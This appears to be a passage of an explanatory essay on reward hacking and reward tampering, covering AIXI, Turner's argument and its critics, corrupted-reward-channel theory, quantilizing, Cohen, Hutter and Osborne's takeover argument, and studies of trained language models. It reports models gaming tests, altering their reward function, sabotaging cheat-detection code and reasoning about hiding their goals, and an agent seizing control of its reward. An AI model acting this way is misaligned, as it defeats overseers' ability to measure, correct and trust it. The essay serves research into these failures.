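In another run, he gave his version of AIXI a strong initial belief that the neighboring squares were traps where it would lose 5 points per step forever. There were no traps, but the agent stayed in its corner for the whole run, losing 1 point per step. AIXI's behavior depends heavily on its starting beliefs, and a language model gets its starting beliefs from human writing rather than from the universal prior.

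Better hardware and training may shrink these differences. The objection that remains is that even a very capable network might not be pursuing reward.

### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that people had confused what trains an agent with what the agent wants. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. AIXI is a reward optimizer by definition, but Turner thought networks trained by reinforcement learning probably would not be, because reward only strengthens whatever produced the behavior before it.

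Suppose a robot puts trash away on half of its attempts, wanders off on nearly all the others, and presses its own reward button once in 10,000. It has a 90% chance of never pressing the button in 1,000 attempts. If it never does, training strengthens putting trash away but not pressing the button. AIXI could work out from its model of the world that pressing the button would produce reward, and press it without having tried it before.

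Turner thought that the robot would leave the button alone even after it understood what the button did. By then it would care about trash, and it would foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that cared about pressing buttons. This is Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals, used here as a reason to doubt that the robot would wirehead.

Some learning methods provably converge on the behavior with the highest reward. Turner replied that the proofs require the agent to try everything. If the proofs applied to people, he argued, everyone would eventually learn to travel across the world to take the most rewarding drug. An AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself, so he did not expect anyone to build one that explored this way.

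Another objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answered that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If robots earn reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, a robot that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but that isn't most people's main aim in life.

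He accepted that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward never varied. He thought this had no practical bearing on alignment, because he knew of no trained system that becomes more like AIXI as it improves. He was less sure about agents trained on many different tasks. Reward may be the only thing those tasks have in common, so training might strengthen thoughts about reward more than thoughts about any one task. He also had not analyzed agents that begin as language models. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's behavior directly rather than having it search through predicted futures.

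### What the critics replied

Paul Christiano replied beneath the essay that if a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever will bring reward tends to do better than a policy of trying to complete the task, so training should favor the first. Suppose a grader's score agrees with the real task in 95 of 100 exercises, and in the other five only a bad answer gets full marks. A network that pursues the task collects 95 points, and one that pursues the score collects 100. If the score and the task always agreed, training would not favor either policy. Christiano thought the essay's conclusion depended on perfect agreement, which he considered an extremely strong condition.

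Even with limited exploration, Turner's argument does not fully hold. If the button-pressing robot made a million attempts at its original rates, it would press the button about 100 times. Developers train large systems at a similar scale, so they can expect to see rare behavior, and each success makes that behavior more likely. Turner advised keeping the button out of reach until the AI could foresee what pressing it would do.

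Other critics objected that the essay covered too few systems. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, chooses moves by searching ahead for the best predicted result, so it resembles AIXI more than Turner's robot. One critic argued that the claim also fails for people and language models, and cited reward hacking as proof. That goes too far, since developers have mostly trained language models with policy-gradient methods, and a model can exploit flaws in its scoring without having reward as its goal.

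One commenter suggested a weaker claim, that a trained agent may or may not end up trying to maximize reward. The objections don't refute this claim, and it is enough to show that conclusions about AIXI can't be applied directly to trained networks. Researchers therefore have to find out what each kind of training produces.

In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner gave up his earlier argument that an agent cannot come to seek reward early in training because it does not yet know what reward is. Language models have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. They may also have read the stereotype that clever AIs always chase reward, and may imitate it. He still predicted that ordinary training would not produce a reward optimizer. He would consider himself wrong if someone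 published a system that, after ordinary training, chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal itself.

### Exploiting a score and altering a signal

Much of this dispute arises because people use "reward hacking" for two different things. One is exploiting a badly designed score, where the agent scores highly in a way its designers did not intend while the scoring system works as built. The other is wireheading, where the agent alters the signal that carries the score, so that the score no longer depends on what the agent achieved.

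In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a point each time a diamond enters a box, with two diamonds and five rocks nearby.

| What the agent does | Points | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Puts both diamonds in the box | 2 | None |
| Takes one diamond out and puts it back 50 times | 50 or more | Exploits the score |
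| Changes the rule so that rocks count instead | 5 | Alters the signal |
| Makes the sensor mistake rocks for diamonds | 7 | Alters the signal |

The last two differ in where the agent interferes, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats them separately as tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input. An agent that evaluates its plans with its current reward function, like the realistic agent of 2016, gains nothing by changing that function. It would still move the same diamond in and out of the box, because the current function rewards that.

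Scoring rules often go wrong because they reward the means as well as the end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that people's reward functions often mix what they want with their beliefs about how to get it. If a teacher gives 1 point for a finished essay and 0.15 for each hour in the library, ten hours of sitting there earns more than the essay. This happens even though no one has altered a signal and the students understand the score perfectly.

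### One model for both failures

Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau, Hutter and Legg (2017) brought the two problems together in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They wanted results that would apply to far weaker systems than AIXI. One of their examples was a real agent that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark had trained on a boat-racing game. It earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race. Another was an imaginary household robot that learns it can get the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor.

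In their model, every state *s* of the world has a true reward and an observed reward:

```
observed reward(s)  =  C_s( true reward(s) )
```

C_s determines how the reward is distorted in state s. In a state without distortion it leaves the reward unchanged, and in the shower it turns every reward into 1. The agent sees only the reward after any distortion, but the researchers judge it by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew everything from the start.

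If any distortion is possible, no agent can do well in every world. Each world has a mirror image in which every true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the distortions hide the change. The agent observes the same things in both, so its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step whatever it does. In at least one of them, its regret is therefore at least half of the worst possible. The robot cannot tell from its observations whether the shower reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is real, or the other way around.

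They then made the problem much easier by assuming that the agent could go anywhere and stay there, that most states had a high true reward, and that only a few states were corrupt. Suppose there are ten states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two are corrupt. An ordinary reward-seeking agent settles in the state showing 1. If that state's true reward is 0.1 and the state showing 0.1 has a true reward of 1, the agent loses 0.9 per step forever.

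Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent which treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. It has no incentive to deceive itself, but it still has to guess which state is best, and none of its observations would correct a wrong guess. This makes it less likely that designers can solve the problem just by telling an agent to pursue the true reward.

The agent does better if it can learn about a state without being in it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the shower's reward only by standing there, where its sensor fails. If it could ask someone in the kitchen, or read stories about what people do in showers, it could compare reports. Everitt and colleagues proved that the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2*q* places, where *q* is the largest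 possible number of corrupt places. With one corrupt place, reports from three places are enough, because at least two will be right.

The other remedy is to stop the agent from always taking the option that looks best. A "quantilizing" agent, an idea from the MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, picks at random among all the options that look good enough. Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt. The agent chooses among states with an observed reward of at least 0.968, and under the assumptions above there are about 32 of them. It picks the corrupt one at most about 3% of the time, and its average regret is at most about 0.06. If a quarter of the states may be corrupt, the bound on regret rises to 0.75. Quantilizing therefore protects an agent only when false rewards are rare, which may not be true of tasks with an easy way to cheat.

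These theorems still concern idealized agents. Everitt and colleagues note that some simple learning methods, including basic Q-learning, eventually behave like their reward-seeking agent, but they do not claim this for large neural networks. Their model does show that the problem can arise without superhuman intelligence, because one state with a false high reward is enough if the learner finds it and keeps returning to it.

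The AIXIjs demonstration, in which the agent heads straight for a square that maximizes its reward, exaggerates the incentive to tamper. In Aslanides' grid, the agent loses 1 point for each move and gets 100 from the dispenser. After it visits the tampering square, it gets about 10¹⁶ points every step, or 100 trillion times as much as from the dispenser. With rewards that large, the agent would go to the square even if it saw only a one-in-a-billion chance that tampering would work. Hutter caps rewards at 1, so his agent would need to be far more confident.

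### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's assumptions

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argued that an advanced agent would come to tamper with its reward even if its designers meant the reward as information about something else. In their example, a reliable box displays a number for how good the world is, and a camera sends the number to the agent as its reward. As long as the camera points at the box, the agent's observations fit two explanations, either that it gets reward when the world is good or that it gets reward when the camera sees a high number.

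The agent can test whether its reward depends on the world or on what the camera sees by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose it expects to live for 1,000 steps and gets a reward of 0.8 per step by doing its task. If the reward depends on the world, it loses one step's reward, 0.8, by testing. If the reward depends on the camera, it gains 0.2 per step, or 200 in total. The test is worthwhile if the agent gives the camera explanation a probability above 0.4%. Once the test succeeds, the agent has a strong reason to keep the card there and stop anyone from moving it.

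In an article carried by The Decoder, the three argued that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The agent could always use more energy to make its reward a little more secure, and people need some of that energy to grow food. The argument rests on assumptions that apply to trained networks to different degrees:

| Assumption about an advanced agent | Where it could fail |
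|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | The system is narrow, like a chess program |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning, and acts on them rationally | The network follows trained habits and does not plan experiments |
| It has no strong built-in preference for the goal its designers meant | Training or human writing has given it one |
| Testing the two explanations is cheap | Someone is watching and would retrain it |
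| It has enough possible actions for some plan to seize control of its reward | It can only choose moves on a board |
| It can probably beat a weaker opponent at any game that it is possible to win | People control its power supply and act early |

The first assumption seemed less plausible in 2022 than it does now. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that internet access gives an AI a wide range of actions, and many systems now have that access. The last assumption is reasonable for a contest between equals with equal resources, but people would start out controlling the computers and the electricity, and the law would favor them.

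The second and third assumptions are the most doubtful for trained networks, and Turner's essay disputes both. Training has already given his robot habits concerned with trash, and the robot does not treat its goal as an unknown fact about which signal gives reward. In the calculation above, a preference of more than about 250 to 1 for the intended goal would stop the agent from running the test. AIXI has no such preference, but a network that learned from human writing might. Nobody has measured this preference in such a network, and the threshold depends on how much the agent loses by running the test and how far ahead it plans.

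The post *AI X-risk >35% Mostly Based on a Recent Peer-Reviewed Argument* defends the paper by going through its assumptions one by one, and bases most of a high estimate of existential risk on them. But the defense depends on the agent planning for reward, and whether neural networks do this is in dispute.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid this problem, including short-sighted agents, agents that imitate people, and quantilizing, and raise concerns about each. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), an earlier paper from the same line of work, describes an agent that cares only about the reward in its current episode, which lasts a fixed number of steps. This removes the motive for a long campaign to seize the reward, provided that the agent cannot affect the outside world within an episode. A human mentor does the exploring, and the agent needs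 the mentor less over time. The paper proves that the agent eventually earns at least nearly as much reward as the mentor would.

### What trained systems have done

By 2025, the most capable language models commonly exploited scores. Turner gives the example of models writing programs that pass their tests without doing what the tests check for. He calls this specification gaming and considers it almost the only kind of reward hacking anyone had observed.

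Turner had less evidence about whether models would alter the reward signal itself. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had trained a model in settings where it could game its score in increasingly serious ways, then given it a chance to change its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This supports his view that ordinary training rarely produces a drive to tamper. But the training encouraged tampering only indirectly, and the rate may differ in later models.

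Anthropic published a larger study in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where they knew cheating would work. The model learned to cheat, and at the same point it began to misbehave in tests that had nothing to do with its score. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its answers included reasoning about hiding them.

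The researchers then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable during it. The model still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90%. AIXI would care about its trainers' approval only if that approval affected its reward. The two training runs rewarded the same behavior but produced models that acted very differently elsewhere, so reward alone did not determine what the model learned. This fits Turner's account of reward and not a simple reward maximizer. The rest of the study is less favorable to his view, because it shows that training on a flawed score can do harm well beyond the task.

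Turner warns that a model's written reasoning is ambiguous, so reading it does not settle why the model cheats. A model that writes about getting a high score may want the score for its own sake, want it as a means to something else, or be using the phrase loosely to mean doing the job well. It may also be repeating a way of talking about AI picked up from its training text.

### Which of the 2011 predictions these cases resemble

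The closest match is between the racing boat and the robot that Ring and Orseau used to introduce their paper. The robot earned reward for exploring and drove in circles, and the boat did almost the same thing. Both agents used the scoring system as it was built, so neither case tests the delusion box.

Models that cheat on programming tests look more like Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent than their reward-seeking one. The goal-seeking agent was designed to seek certain observations, such as a picture of a cup in its gripper, and it faked them when that was quicker than fetching the cup. A passing test is likewise an observation, meant to show that a program works. The resemblance is only in behavior, because Ring and Orseau specified their agent's goal and worked out what it would do, while researchers studying a trained model have to guess its goal from what it does.

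One reply to Turner's later essay described a case that is harder to classify. Someone asked an AI to make a function run faster, and the AI made the timer report zero. Turner's critic considered this tampering with the reward itself. Another commenter treated the timer as an input to the reward, like a camera. On that reading, the case is close to a delusion box, since the AI falsified the observation used to calculate its success. The disagreement also suggests that whether an AI has exploited a score or altered a signal depends on what one counts as part of the scoring system.

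Ring and Orseau claimed that an agent which maximizes reward, and is confident enough that it can alter its reward, will do so. The rarity of tampering with the reward function does not contradict this claim, because a model that leaves its reward function alone may not be maximizing reward, or may not be confident enough that it can alter it. Eight trials in 33,000 are therefore evidence that this model was not such an agent, but they don't show what such an agent would do. Several replies to Turner questioned whether the difference matters in practice, since a deployed model usually has no reward signal to alter. Others answered that the difference changes what developers should protect, and that future models may go on learning from rewards after release.

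None of these cases tests the claim that a knowledge-seeking agent would leave the delusion box alone, because developers trained these systems to improve their task scores, not to learn as much as possible.

In Anthropic's sabotage result, the model worked against tools that could have exposed its cheating, somewhat as Ring and Orseau's deluded agent guards its code against its supervisors. But the model did this in a separate test, where its reward was not at stake, so the calculation that makes the deluded agent defend itself does not explain the sabotage. These cases did not test the simpleton gambit, because nobody offered the models a reward for becoming a simpler program.
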